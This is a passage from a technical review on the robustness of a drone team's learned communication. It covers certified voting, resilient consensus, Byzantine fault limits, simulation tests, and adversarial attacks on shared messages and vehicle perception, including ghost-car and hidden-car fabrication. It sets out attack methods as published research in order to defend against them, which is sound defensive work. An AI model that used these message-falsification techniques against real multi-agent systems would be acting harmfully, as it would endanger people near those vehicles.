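Voting among discrete actions has a different weakness, which appears even without an attacker. Suppose a crane is hidden behind a tank and only one neighbour can see it. The policy brakes if either message in a pair reports the crane. Only 8 of the 36 pairs include the neighbour who sees it, so the other 28 vote to fly on. Flying on easily passes the 16-vote test, and it is an action that clean messages would suggest, because most pairs of honest messages don't mention the crane. If two of the nine messages are false, braking is certain to get 16 votes only if at least three of the seven honest neighbours report the crane. The rule that prevents a single false message from controlling the drone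 therefore also blocks a single true one, and when drones spread out to inspect a site, often only one neighbour can see a hazard.

If a drone instead braked as soon as any neighbour reported an obstacle, it would respond even when only one neighbour had seen the obstacle. But one compromised drone could then halt the team at any time. The developer could use this rule near structures, where an unnecessary stop does little harm, and keep the vote for decisions where neighbours have overlapping information.

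Sun and colleagues also prove guarantees for the total reward over a run. With discrete actions, if both conditions hold at every step, an attacked agent's total is no lower than the lowest total the policy could earn from random groups of clean messages. The guarantee no longer applies if a check fails at even one step, and a twenty-minute drone flight has 12,000 steps. The developer also cannot measure the lowest possible total directly. Sun and colleagues propose estimating it from training runs, but this gives only the lowest total seen so far.

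The result for continuous actions is weaker:

$$V_{\text{attacked}} \ge V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $V_{\max}$ is its largest possible size. For any two actions within the clean range, $\epsilon_R$ is the greatest difference in immediate reward and $\epsilon_P$ is the greatest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_P$ of only 0.01, the formula subtracts 0.99 times $V_{\max}$, which leaves almost nothing guaranteed. The guarantee is even weaker for a drone in still air, because its next position follows exactly from its speed. Two different speeds therefore never lead to the same position, and $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2. The guarantee about single actions is the useful part in an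 assurance case for the drones.

### When most of the messages are wrong

AME assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false. Any rule that uses only the messages needs a limit of this kind. Suppose four neighbours place the crane 40 metres away and five place it 90 metres away. If any five messages could be false, the drone cannot tell from the messages alone which group is right. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), a paper on teams of language models, cites earlier studies in which majority voting became much less effective once at least half of the agents were malicious.

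The limit is on the number of messages, so it depends on the fixed list of keys that stops one drone from posing as several. It also depends on errors being largely independent. If each of the nine messages is independently wrong 1% of the time, three or more are wrong in about one step in 12,500, or roughly once per flight. If instead a tenth of those errors come from satellite interference that affects all nine drones at once, each message is still wrong 1% of the time, but all nine are wrong together in one step in a thousand, or twelve times per flight.

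Common-cause errors like this are the exception to Sun and colleagues' argument that natural errors are no worse than attacks, and the vote does not detect them. If all nine positions shift in the same direction, all 36 pairs may still agree, and the drone's check would then pass with the highest possible score.

In the digit task, AME still performed well when six of the eight messages an agent received were random noise. Random errors differ from one another, so the votes they influence tend to scatter. An error with a common cause makes those votes agree, so testing with independent noise in many channels can't replace testing with one shared error. Protection against a shared error has to come from information with a different source, such as the drone's own range finder or a second positioning system.

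*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) drops the assumption that only a limited number of channels are corrupted. Without that assumption, a guarantee needs some other limit on the attacker, such as on the size of each change, because messages that could all contain anything would carry no information. A size limit would suit satellite interference that shifts all nine positions by up to three metres. Policy smoothing can provide certificates for such small changes by adding random noise to a policy's inputs and calculating how far the inputs can move before the guarantee fails. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to teams of two and four simulated agents, far fewer than ten.

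### Agreeing on a number

Sometimes the drones need to agree on a value rather than vote on actions. If they plan routes over a crane, for example, they should all assume the same height for it. Usually, each drone repeatedly replaces its estimate with an average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. With this method, one drone that never changes its estimate can pull the whole team to it.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple remedy, the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm (W-MSR). At each step, a drone does the following:

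1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages what remains, including its own value.

$F$ is the number of misbehaving drones that the developer wants to tolerate. Suppose a drone's own estimate is 10 metres, its neighbours send 9, 10, 11, 12 and 90, and $F=1$. The drone discards 90 and 9 and averages 10, 10, 11 and 12, which gives 10.75 metres. A plain average of all six values would be 23.7 metres.

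The drone also discards the honest 9, because it cannot identify which extreme value is false. The attacker gains nothing by exaggerating. If the false message had been 12 instead of 90, the drone would have discarded one of the two twelves and still got 10.75. If that neighbour had honestly sent 10, the result would have been 10.25, so the attacker moved the estimate by half a metre.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if at most $F$ drones misbehave, this rule keeps the honest drones' values within the range in which they started, whatever the network looks like. If the network also has enough links, the honest values move ever closer to a single number.

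The starting range may be too wide for safety. If honest estimates of the crane's height run from 9 to 12 metres, the guarantee allows the team to settle on 9. If the crane is really 12 metres high, drones that plan to clear it by five metres will clear it by two. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that in their simulated network of 14 nodes, a single malicious node could still steer the others to any value within the range. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) raises the same problem for agents that share what they learn during training, where false values inside the accepted range still introduce a systematic bias. It proposes that agents also relay what their neighbours sent, so that each can compare copies of the same information that arrived by different paths. Deployed drones could try a similar comparison for their messages, but that method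 would need its own proof.

Another limit is that the proof shows the values approach each other in the long run, but not how quickly. The drones therefore need to finish agreeing on the crane's height before they plan a route over it.

### How many misbehaving drones a network can tolerate

A misbehaving drone is harder to deal with if it can tell different neighbours different things. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine. Suppose drones A, B and C have to agree, and C tells A to go left and B to go right. If B tells A that C said to go right, A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), classical results show that honest agents can always agree if and only if Byzantine agents make up less than a third of the team and number less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity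 is roughly how many drones must be lost to split the network.

If all ten drones hear each other, the connectivity is nine and the one-third limit is stricter, so the team can tolerate three Byzantine drones. W-MSR can also tolerate three, or four if every drone has to send the same value to everyone, as with a radio broadcast that reaches the whole team. The one-third limit also applies only when a drone cannot prove to others what it was told. With signed messages, A and B could show each other C's two contradictory orders.

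These figures assume that every drone receives messages from all the others, but tanks and chimneys block radio signals. Suppose the team splits into two groups of five, one on each side of a tank. Each drone receives estimates from the four others in its own group and from two drones in the other group. One group starts with an estimate of 10 metres and the other with 12, and the developer has set $F=2$. Every drone then discards the only two values that differ from its own, so the groups never agree, even though every drone sends its actual estimate. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this can happen even in networks with high connectivity.

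They therefore define a stricter property, $(r,s)$-robustness. A network is $(r,s)$-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones $S_1$ and $S_2$, at least one of these conditions holds: every drone in $S_1$ hears at least $r$ drones outside $S_1$, every drone in $S_2$ hears at least $r$ drones outside $S_2$, or at least $s$ drones across the two groups each hear at least $r$ drones outside their own group. When misbehaving drones send the same value to everyone, W-MSR brings the honest drones to agreement if and only if the network is $(F+1,F+1)$-robust. A drone that hears $F+1$ drones outside its group still has one outside value left after discarding $F$. If $F+1$ drones are in that position, at least one of them is honest and will move towards the other group.

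Checking the property means going through every pair of groups. Ten drones form 28,501 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but 30 drones form about 100 trillion. The answer also changes during the flight as the drones move. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers a simpler test based on how many neighbours each honest robot has. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the network does not have to meet the condition at every moment, as long as it does so repeatedly with limited gaps in between. In their simulation, the network was guaranteed to meet it at only one step in ten, and the honest nodes still agreed, but more slowly. Teams that follow a leader face a stricter requirement. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives a guarantee for followers if the network has a stronger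 form of robustness, with $r=2F+1$, at all times.

The proofs can contain mistakes. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, rewrote the W-MSR proof for Coq, a program that checks every logical step. The main theorem was correct, but its wording did not make clear what applies to all cases and what applies only to some, and the proof was missing several steps. The checked version covers networks whose links never change and misbehaving nodes that send everyone the same value. It does not cover moving drones that lose contact behind a tank, or Byzantine drones, which can send different values to different neighbors.

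Resilient consensus has less support from physical experiments than from mathematics. The Automotive Research Center's *Building Resilience and Safety in Autonomous, Networked Teams* (2020) describes field experiments with seven ground robots, in which one misbehaved and the others kept their formation without knowing which one it was. This shows that a resilient algorithm can run on real robots, but one misbehaving robot in seven is a mild test.

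### Certified methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work comes close to what the drones need but does not replace AME. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies LeBlanc and colleagues' idea of network robustness to teams of language models. In a test with seven agents and 30 mathematics problems, performance did not fall steadily as the number of Byzantine agents rose from one to three. The paper describes this as consistent with the theory. But 30 problems is a small sample, and the additional Byzantine agents replaced weak honest ones, so the makeup of the honest group changed too.

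Another approach is to check a policy after it has been trained. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) builds a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, that imitates the policy. A program called a model checker then calculates whether the tree meets stated requirements. The tree imitated the original with 97.9% fidelity and met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety thresholds. In random simulations, the original policies' results on the safety requirements stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the verified values.

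The proof applies only to the tree that copies the trained agent. If the 97.9% figure measures agreement on individual decisions, a drone that acts ten times a second would choose differently from the verified tree about once every five seconds. Random simulation can show that these differences rarely matter in ordinary flight, but an attacker would search for messages that trigger them, so the developer needs a separate argument for falsified messages.

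The method also worked better for policies that exchanged messages from a fixed set of symbols than for policies that exchanged continuous numbers. Their trees had 11.6 to 13.6 percentage points higher fidelity, and verification was three to four times faster. A developer who wants to use formal verification should therefore consider it when designing the messages, before training starts.

Verifying a whole team directly is harder. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much computation it takes to check a team's strategy when the agents see only part of the situation, some agents are hostile, and the probabilities of events are uncertain. Its results support using strategies with limited memory. For the drones, this would favour a policy based on the last few seconds of the flight over one based on the whole flight. A shorter memory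 also limits how long a false message can influence the policy, which matters for AME because its proof takes the drone's own history as given.

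## Simulation experiments with noisy, missing and falsified messages

The certificate for the ten drones covers at most two false messages out of nine. A simulator can test cases beyond this, because a programmer can make it drop, delay or falsify any message and then count the crashes. But each run is evidence only about the errors in that run, so the value of a simulation study depends on which errors it includes. Simulated noise should resemble the errors that the drones will meet on site, and simulated attacks should be the worst that the attacker in the threat model could produce.

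### Lost messages and message dropout

The simplest model of a bad link either delivers a message or deletes it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, the simulator multiplies the message that agent $i$ sends to agent $j$ by a link status $\iota^{ij}$, which is 1 when the link works and 0 when it does not, so the receiver gets either the original message or zeros. The researchers either made the link jump at random between a good state and several bad ones or made its status depend on the distance between the two agents.

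Researchers trained a team on perfect messages to play a simulated game of tag, then tested it on links that lost messages. Its average reward was 75.9 when every message arrived, 54.4 with the heaviest random losses and 1.5 with the heaviest distance-based losses. The researchers suspect that the random losses were too rare or too brief to disrupt the critical moments of the 25-step game. A developer who had tested only random losses would have been much too confident in the team.

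Message dropout, which Kim, Cho and Sung proposed in 2019, trains a policy to cope with missing messages by deleting incoming messages at random with a fixed probability. After training, the dropout stops and the policy uses every message that arrives. Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) is similar in that it passes only $k$ messages to the policy.

The table shows average rewards in three games, first with every message delivered and then with the heaviest distance-based message loss. In Reference, each agent has to reach a target that only the other agent knows. In Adversary, a team has to reach a target without revealing it to an opponent.

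| Messages deleted in training | Tag | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 → 1.5 | 51.0 → 4.0 | −6.7 → −45.3 |
| 20% | 70.3 → 68.7 | 54.4 → 52.8 | −6.8 → −27.3 |
| 50% | 65.9 → 66.3 | 51.6 → 53.2 | −6.6 → −7.7 |
| 80% | 72.1 → 71.4 | 38.0 → 34.6 | −6.7 → −6.8 |

Every dropout rate helped on bad links, but no single rate was best. Deleting 20% was too little for Adversary, while deleting 80% lowered the reward in Reference even on perfect links, probably because the agents there cannot find their targets without each other. Rewards varied widely, and in Tag the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but chance is much less likely to explain the collapse of the teams trained without dropout.

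The dropout rate also determines which situations the ten drones encounter in training. If the program deletes each of the nine messages independently with a probability of 0.2, a drone receives all nine in 13% of steps and none in about one step in two million, so the policy gets almost no training for jamming. At a rate of 0.8, a drone receives none in 13% of steps but almost never receives all nine. The developer would do better to combine light dropout with stretches of several seconds in which no messages arrive.

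The researchers' own method adds a change to the reward. In simplified notation, the reward for each step becomes

$$r' = r + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \iota^{ji} I^{ji} - \beta \sum_{j \neq i} (1-\iota^{ji})\, I^{ji},$$

summed over all agents $i$. $I^{ji}$ is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the message from agent $j$ helps to predict the action of agent $i$. Agents earn a bonus for relying on messages that got through and pay a penalty for being swayed by failed ones. With 20% dropout and the heaviest distance-based losses, this raised the average reward in Tag from 68.7 to 138.0. The penalty alone raised it to 120.4.

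Training on the same pattern of message loss as in the test improved scores further. In a game called Spread, with medium distance-based losses, the new method scored −127.6 after training with generic dropout and −98.0 after training with the matched pattern. Developers seldom know the real pattern so precisely, and the comparison does not include a team trained on one pattern and tested on another.

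This link model treats interference, delay and loss alike as a failed link, so a late message is lost and a distorted one is replaced with zeros. A real drone may instead receive a position report that is half a second old, and trusting that report can be worse than having none. Earlier researchers handled delay by buffering recent messages or by letting agents learn how long to wait for each other. Waiting also has drawbacks for a drone that travels a metre every tenth of a second.

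### Compressed messages and narrow channels

If a radio channel is too narrow for full messages, agents can send shorter ones. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) tested this in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* with a method called MARC. During training, an extra network predicts each agent's next observation from earlier messages and observations, which leads the agents to send more informative messages.

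Pina and colleagues compressed messages of ten numbers with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the numbers as the strengths of ten waves, from slow to fast. The sender transmitted only eight, six, four or two of the strengths, and the receiver rebuilt an approximate message from them. In simulated StarCraft battles, performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned the tasks. In one battle, teams with compressed messages did much better than a team without messages.

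Pina and colleagues present this as a way to study lost or dropped messages, but it is milder than actual message loss because every message arrives and each one loses the same kind of detail.

Canesse and colleagues limited the total amount that each agent could send:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a message, $k$ is the number of rounds of messages per time step, and $\sigma$ is the share of the team that each agent sends to. A drone that broadcasts one message of 64 numbers to the whole team at each step needs $\beta = 64$. Canesse and colleagues tested seven limits on $\beta$, from 64 down to 1. In many designs, a shorter message also shrinks the internal representation that the policy uses to choose actions. Their design, SLIM, keeps the two separate. It lost little performance as the limit tightened, apart from a minor drop at a simulated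 road junction, while most other designs degraded more.

In both studies, the agents trained under the same limit they later faced, so the results apply to channels whose capacity the developer knows in advance. They do not cover a team that trains on a high-capacity channel and then loses most of that capacity to interference.

SLIM can also store every message since the start of a run and use all of them. This helped simulated predators find a stationary prey, since an old sighting was still correct. A false message would also stay in the store, and Canesse and colleagues did not test its effect.

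### A teammate that breaks down

Unlike the experiments above, in which every sender worked properly, *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (Pina and De Silva, 2025) made one of four agents malfunction. The agents were simulated lumberjacks with 100 steps to cut 12 trees, and each tree needed between one and four of them at once. After 500,000 training steps, one lumberjack began to act at random. It recovered at step 800,000 in one version of the experiment and never recovered in the other.

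Every team's reward dropped sharply when an agent broke down, whether or not the agents exchanged messages. Teams that exchanged messages recovered faster once the broken agent worked again. If it stayed broken, no team recovered. Pina and De Silva concluded that communication can become redundant in that case, although the teams that exchanged messages still had slightly higher rewards.

They suggest that the other agents could not tell which teammate had broken down and continued to rely on its messages. That may be right, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of a working agent. Three lumberjacks cannot cut a tree that needs four, whatever messages they exchange, and teams without messages suffered a similar fall in performance. The broken agent also did not send false messages in this version. Its communication network still encoded what the agent observed, although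 from places where a working lumberjack would not have gone. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting one agent act at random while withholding its messages from the others.

In another version, Pina and De Silva scrambled all messages before sending them. The team of agents still learned the task if the broken agent recovered, and the researchers inferred that the team had learned to ignore misleading messages. However, they scrambled the messages with the inverse of the cosine transform, a fixed operation that loses no information, so a network that is still learning could adapt to the new code instead. Deployed drones with fixed policies could not adapt, so a pre-deployment test should freeze the policy before introducing the fault.

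### An attacker who picks the most influential messages

Standen and colleagues froze the victims' networks and looked for damaging message errors rather than typical ones. Their attacker knows the victim's whole network and alters some of the messages that one agent receives, moving each message by a distance of at most 1.

The attacker first works out which messages matter. For each number in a message, it calculates how strongly a tiny change would push the victim towards a bad decision. It then adds up the sizes of these effects:

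$$P(i,j) = \sum_n \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j,n}} \right|$$

Here $m_{j,n}$ is the $n$-th number in the message from agent $j$ to the victim $i$, and $L$ is a loss function that defines what counts as a bad decision. The attacker alters the $k$ messages with the highest scores. It chooses as its victim the agent whose top $k$ messages have the highest total score, and attacks at any step where that total exceeds a threshold.

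The usual loss function, called untargeted, treats any change of action as a success. That is a weak goal, because a drone that passes a tank on the left instead of the right is still safe. Standen and colleagues proposed two others, based on the victim's estimates of the future reward from each action. The maximum loss pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst. The weighted loss pushes it towards all poor actions in proportion to how poor they are, which makes a change of action more likely but less harmful.

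The experiments used five tasks. In one, three agents search for a location; in two, three predators catch prey; and in the other two, cars cross one or four road junctions without colliding. In each task, agents either shared everything they observed or used a learned code with four possible messages. Attacks fell on roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the time steps. The new methods improved on earlier attacks in half of the thirty resulting scenarios.

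Choosing messages by score did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 cases, though many of these were ties. Choosing by score helped the attacker most where random choice did little damage. In one predator task with the learned code, the reward was 35.5 without an attack. An attacker using the maximum loss on three quarters of the steps lowered it to 33.7 with random messages and to 29.7 with the highest-scoring ones.

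The timing of an attack could matter far more. The table covers the task with four junctions and up to 20 cars that share their observations. The first two attacks altered randomly chosen messages in the same way and differed only in their timing and victims.

| How the attacker picks moments and victims | Attacked steps on which the victim changed its action | Collisions per run when attacking 25%, 50% and 75% of steps |
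|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Highest ratio of best to worst action rating | 100% | 0.17, 0.16, 0.17 |
| Largest gap between best and worst action rating | 96% | 8.1, 15.2, 22.0 |
| Message scores with the weighted loss | 99% | 13.6, 17.3, 15.3 |

The attack in the second row changed the victim's action every time but did almost no harm, because these cars can only stop or go, and at most moments the choice hardly matters. A tester who counted changed actions would have rated this attack the strongest in the table. The last row shows that attacking more often can do less damage, so testing only the highest attack rate may miss the worst result.

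The learned code was much more robust than shared observations. At the single junction, the attack with the maximum loss on three quarters of the steps caused 1.6 collisions per run among cars that shared observations, and 0.01 among cars that used the code. Standen and colleagues suggest protecting such codes further by having the receiver replace each message with the nearest valid one. Their valid messages, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at least 2 apart, so this would undo any change smaller than 1. It would not stop an attacker who can swap one valid message for another.

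Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the search task with shared observations, the reward rose from 1.56 to about 2 when the attacker attacked on a quarter of the steps. The attack relies on the victim's ratings of its own actions, which were evidently wrong in places, so even an attacker with complete knowledge of the victim did not always find the worst case. The experiments did not test defended agents, noise or delay.

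### Searching for the worst case

Random tests are well suited to checking how agents handle noise. If 10,000 simulated flights with randomly drawn noise all end safely, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 flights would end badly, provided the simulated noise matches the real noise.

Such a percentage does not apply to an attack, because an attacker does not choose at random. Suppose that one in every 100,000 combinations of moment, victim and false messages leads to a crash. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 90% chance of finding none of these combinations, but a capable attacker would search for one. The developer therefore has to search as well. A twenty-minute flight has 12,000 steps, ten possible victims and 36 pairs of neighbours that could send false messages. That makes 4.3 million combinations, not counting the different contents the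 false messages could have. A method like that of Standen and colleagues can rank these combinations so that the computing time goes to the most dangerous ones.

For the drones, the search should minimise the distance to the nearest structure, because the safety claim is about that distance. It should start from many points on the route, with the defences switched on and the attacker aware of them. It should also use more than one attack method. Gradients are of little use against a vote or a rounding rule, because a tiny change to a message usually doesn't change the outcome, so a gradient attack may fail against a defended drone that a different attack would crash. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only needs to observe what happens after each false message.

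When a search finds a crash, the developer has a case to fix and can keep it as a test for every later version of the policy. A search that finds no crash is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these methods did not find one in the computing time they were given. The assurance case should state both the methods and the computing time.

### Learned defences since 2020

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied a self-interested agent that used a shared channel to mislead others. They then retrained the deceived agents, a form of adversarial training, in which a policy is trained against attacks until it can handle them. Xue, Qiu and colleagues objected in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2022) that retraining only adapts agents to the attacks they have met. Sun and colleagues' later results with adaptive attackers support this objection.

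Also in 2020, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok built a filter on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. The filter estimates how probable each message is, and the receiver gives improbable messages less weight. If eight neighbours report a crane and the ninth reports open air, the receiver gives the ninth report little weight. Xue and colleagues point out that the filter works only for agents that already weigh messages by relevance, and that it was a defence against random attacks. It was unclear how well it would work against messages designed to look plausible.

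Xue and colleagues trained an attacker that controls the outgoing messages of a compromised agent, which otherwise behaves normally. The attacker adds a disturbance to each message and gains reward when the team loses reward, with a penalty for large changes. Unlike the attacker of Standen and colleagues, it does not require knowledge of the victim's network.

Their defence has two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to restore suspicious messages to their original content. Both are trained on examples from the simulator, where the developers know which messages they falsified and the original contents. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. A drone receives 108,000 messages per flight, so if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest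 messages, the reconstructor would process about 1,080 of them per drone and flight.

Xue and colleagues warn that the filter can quickly lose its effect once attackers know about it and adjust. They therefore train both sides in rounds, adding new attackers and new filters that respond to the existing ones. The aim is the filter with the best worst-case result:

$$\max_{\text{filter}} \ \min_{\text{attacker}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

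Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The filter's effectiveness is still limited by the quality of the attackers found during training. Xue and colleagues also assume that malicious agents do not cooperate, but an attacker who has taken over two drones has no reason not to coordinate them.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites both filters as earlier work but tests three newer defences. The first two are CroMAC, the multi-view certification method that needs no limit on the number of corrupted channels, and AME, which the paper adds to an existing communication method. The third is the paper's own method, Herm, which represents each concept in a message by a long random list of numbers, typically up to 256, and combines the lists. Random lists of that length differ so much that a receiver can still recognise them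 after noise has changed many of the numbers.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs in two of the tasks under a one-step gradient-based attack. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors have to reach a goal at the same moment. The other task is a StarCraft battle.

| Task and defence | No attack | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
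| Hallway, AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway, Herm | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| Battle, CroMAC | 64.5 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Battle, AME | 77.8 | 60.8 | 34.2 | 6.2 |
| Battle, Herm | 79.0 | 68.5 | 35.5 | 25.1 |

AME failed in Hallway even without an attack. Song and colleagues explain that every message is essential there, so a method that acts on small groups of messages cannot work. The drones would have the same difficulty with a crane that only one neighbour can see. AME's proof assumes that only a minority of messages are false, but the attack formula sets no limit on how many messages change. The results under attack therefore do not contradict the proof, but show what can happen outside its conditions.

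Herm did well in Hallway, but in the battle its success rate fell from 79.0% to 25.1%. The worst case may be lower still, because Song and colleagues used an attack designed to change the victim's behaviour in any way, a goal that proved weak at the four junctions. They also ran a five-step version, which would normally be stronger. At strength 0.3 in Hallway, however, CroMAC succeeded in 39.5% of runs under the five-step attack, compared with 6.0% under the one-step attack. The five-step attack was probably weaker because it also had to keep the total change to each message within a limit. Developers who compare defences should therefore use each defence's lowest score across several attacks.

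### Radio, shared faults and untested attackers

None of these experiments included a real radio. Canesse and colleagues left delay, packet loss, routing and competition between senders for the same channel out of their measure of bandwidth. At the industrial site, ten drones that transmit at once will interfere with each other, and steel tanks will block or reflect their signals. A drone behind a tank would then lose messages when it depends on them most. Dropping messages at a fixed random rate does not reproduce this connection. In the game of tag, the team did far worse when losses depended on where the agents were, although the amount of loss may also have differed.

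The developer can narrow this gap by recording which messages get through on test flights and replaying the pattern in the simulator. The recordings will cover only the weather, routes and equipment of those flights.

The experiments also treat most faults as separate. Song and colleagues added independent random noise to each channel, and Pina and De Silva broke one agent at a time. The developer should also simulate common-cause errors, which are easy to program, for example by shifting all nine position reports three metres to the east. But the developer has to use operating records and the threat analysis, rather than a simulator, to find out how often satellite interference occurs at the site and whether next month's software update will contain a mistake that affects every drone.

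A search inside the simulator also cannot find attacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out, such as reflections from the mirrors in Walsh and colleagues' wargame.

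## Experiments on vehicles that share what they see

Some further evidence, from real sensors, comes from research on collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data or detections so that each sees more than it could alone. A car about to turn can learn from a car across the junction that a cyclist is approaching behind a parked van. The ten drones do the same when they broadcast obstacles hidden behind tanks.

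### Raw data, feature maps and detected objects

The cars in these experiments rely mainly on lidar, a laser scanner that records nearby surfaces as a cloud of points. A car can share this information at three stages of processing.

In early fusion, a car sends its raw point cloud, and the receiver merges it with its own before detecting objects. This keeps the most detail but uses the most bandwidth.

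In intermediate fusion, the sender's neural network turns the point cloud into a feature map, a grid of numbers that summarise what is at each place. The receiver's network combines the grids from all the cars and then detects objects. Feature maps are learned messages, so a person can't tell by reading one whether it contains a car.

In late fusion, each car detects objects on its own and sends a list of boxes with their positions, sizes and directions. The list is short and readable, but it leaves out anything the sender wasn't sure enough to report. The drones' obstacle reports are a form of late fusion.

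### The first attack on shared feature maps

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, used lidar recordings from real self-driving cars to simulate what other cars in the same scenes would have recorded. One car then sent a feature map altered so slightly that it looked normal. Changes chosen to cause errors had a large effect on the receiver, while random changes of the same size had none. The table gives a detection score that counts both missed and false objects, where 100 is perfect.

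| Cars sharing data | No attack | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

The attack weakened as honest cars joined, because each map then had less influence on the combined result, and strengthened as attackers were added. With three attackers among six cars, the score fell to 51.6 if they acted separately and to 35.1 if they coordinated. Combining the maps with a median instead of an average raised the score against one attacker among six from 76.2 to 86.3, but lowered it by about two points when nobody attacked.

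Training the network against the attack also worked well if it included enough attackers. In a group of four cars, a network trained with one attacker scored 90.0 against one and 75.3 against three.

### Ghost cars and hidden cars

Tu and colleagues' attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible, which makes an attack easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced the attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) and found that it added an average of 56 false objects per lidar frame, many of them off the road. They studied a more dangerous attacker, who makes the victim see one car that isn't there, at a chosen place, or miss one real car.

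The simulated scenes each had three to five connected cars, including one attacker and one victim, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim. The paper's introduction mentions 211 scenarios in total, but its evaluation describes 300 for ghost cars and 300 for hidden cars. A ghost attack succeeded if the victim detected an object that overlapped the chosen place at all, and a hiding attack succeeded if the victim detected nothing there. The last column shows how often the researchers' own detector raised an alarm at the right place.

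| Shared data and attacker's goal | Attack success | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, ghost car | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Raw data, hidden car | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Feature map, ghost car | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Feature map, hidden car | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Detected objects, ghost car | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Detected objects, hidden car | 0.3% | – |

The last row shows an advantage of late fusion. The receiver keeps any object that at least one car reports, so an attacker cannot hide a car by leaving it off its own list if another car reports it. The same rule lets an attacker easily add ghosts, which are objects that do not exist. Similarly, if a drone brakes whenever any neighbour reports an obstacle, an attacker cannot hide an obstacle that another neighbour reports, but it can make the drone brake with a false report.

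Ordinary noise did little to protect the victim. Errors in timing and position hardly affected the attacks, and when the researchers dropped 10% of all messages, at least 60% of attacks still succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also took three real cars to Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan. The cars carried lidar, satellite positioning and radios, and other vehicles served as targets. The researchers recorded eight five-second scenes, then inserted the attacks into the recordings. The attacks succeeded in 79% to 95% of the lidar frames, depending on the method and the goal.

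In one scene, the attacked car was turning right on a green light when Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving program, stopped it for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attacked car was pulling out of a parking place while a real car approached from behind. The attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames, so it became visible too late and Apollo reported a collision. Both outcomes came from replaying recordings, so no car crashed.

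### Comparing maps of free space

The detector, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), assumes that two cars looking at the same patch of road should agree on whether it is empty. Each car broadcasts an occupancy map that marks every area as occupied, free or unknown. The receiving car moves the vehicles on each map to where they should be at the time of its own latest lidar scan, then makes two checks.

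The first compares the maps with each other. Let $O_i$ be the area that car $i$ marks as occupied and $F_j$ the area that car $j$ marks as free. The maps conflict wherever the two overlap:

$$O_i \cap F_j$$

The receiver merges the maps and treats areas where they conflict as unknown. If its own map covers one of those areas, it uses its own sensor data there instead.

The second check compares the merged map with the objects that the car has detected. If $O$ and $F$ are the merged occupied and free areas and $Y$ is the area inside the detected boxes, then

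$$Y \cap F \ \text{ suggests a ghost}, \qquad O \setminus Y \ \text{ suggests a hidden object}.$$

CAD raises an alarm only for conflicts above a set size. The researchers assumed that an attacker would falsify its own occupancy map to match its other lies. The second check can still expose the lie if an honest car sees the same place.

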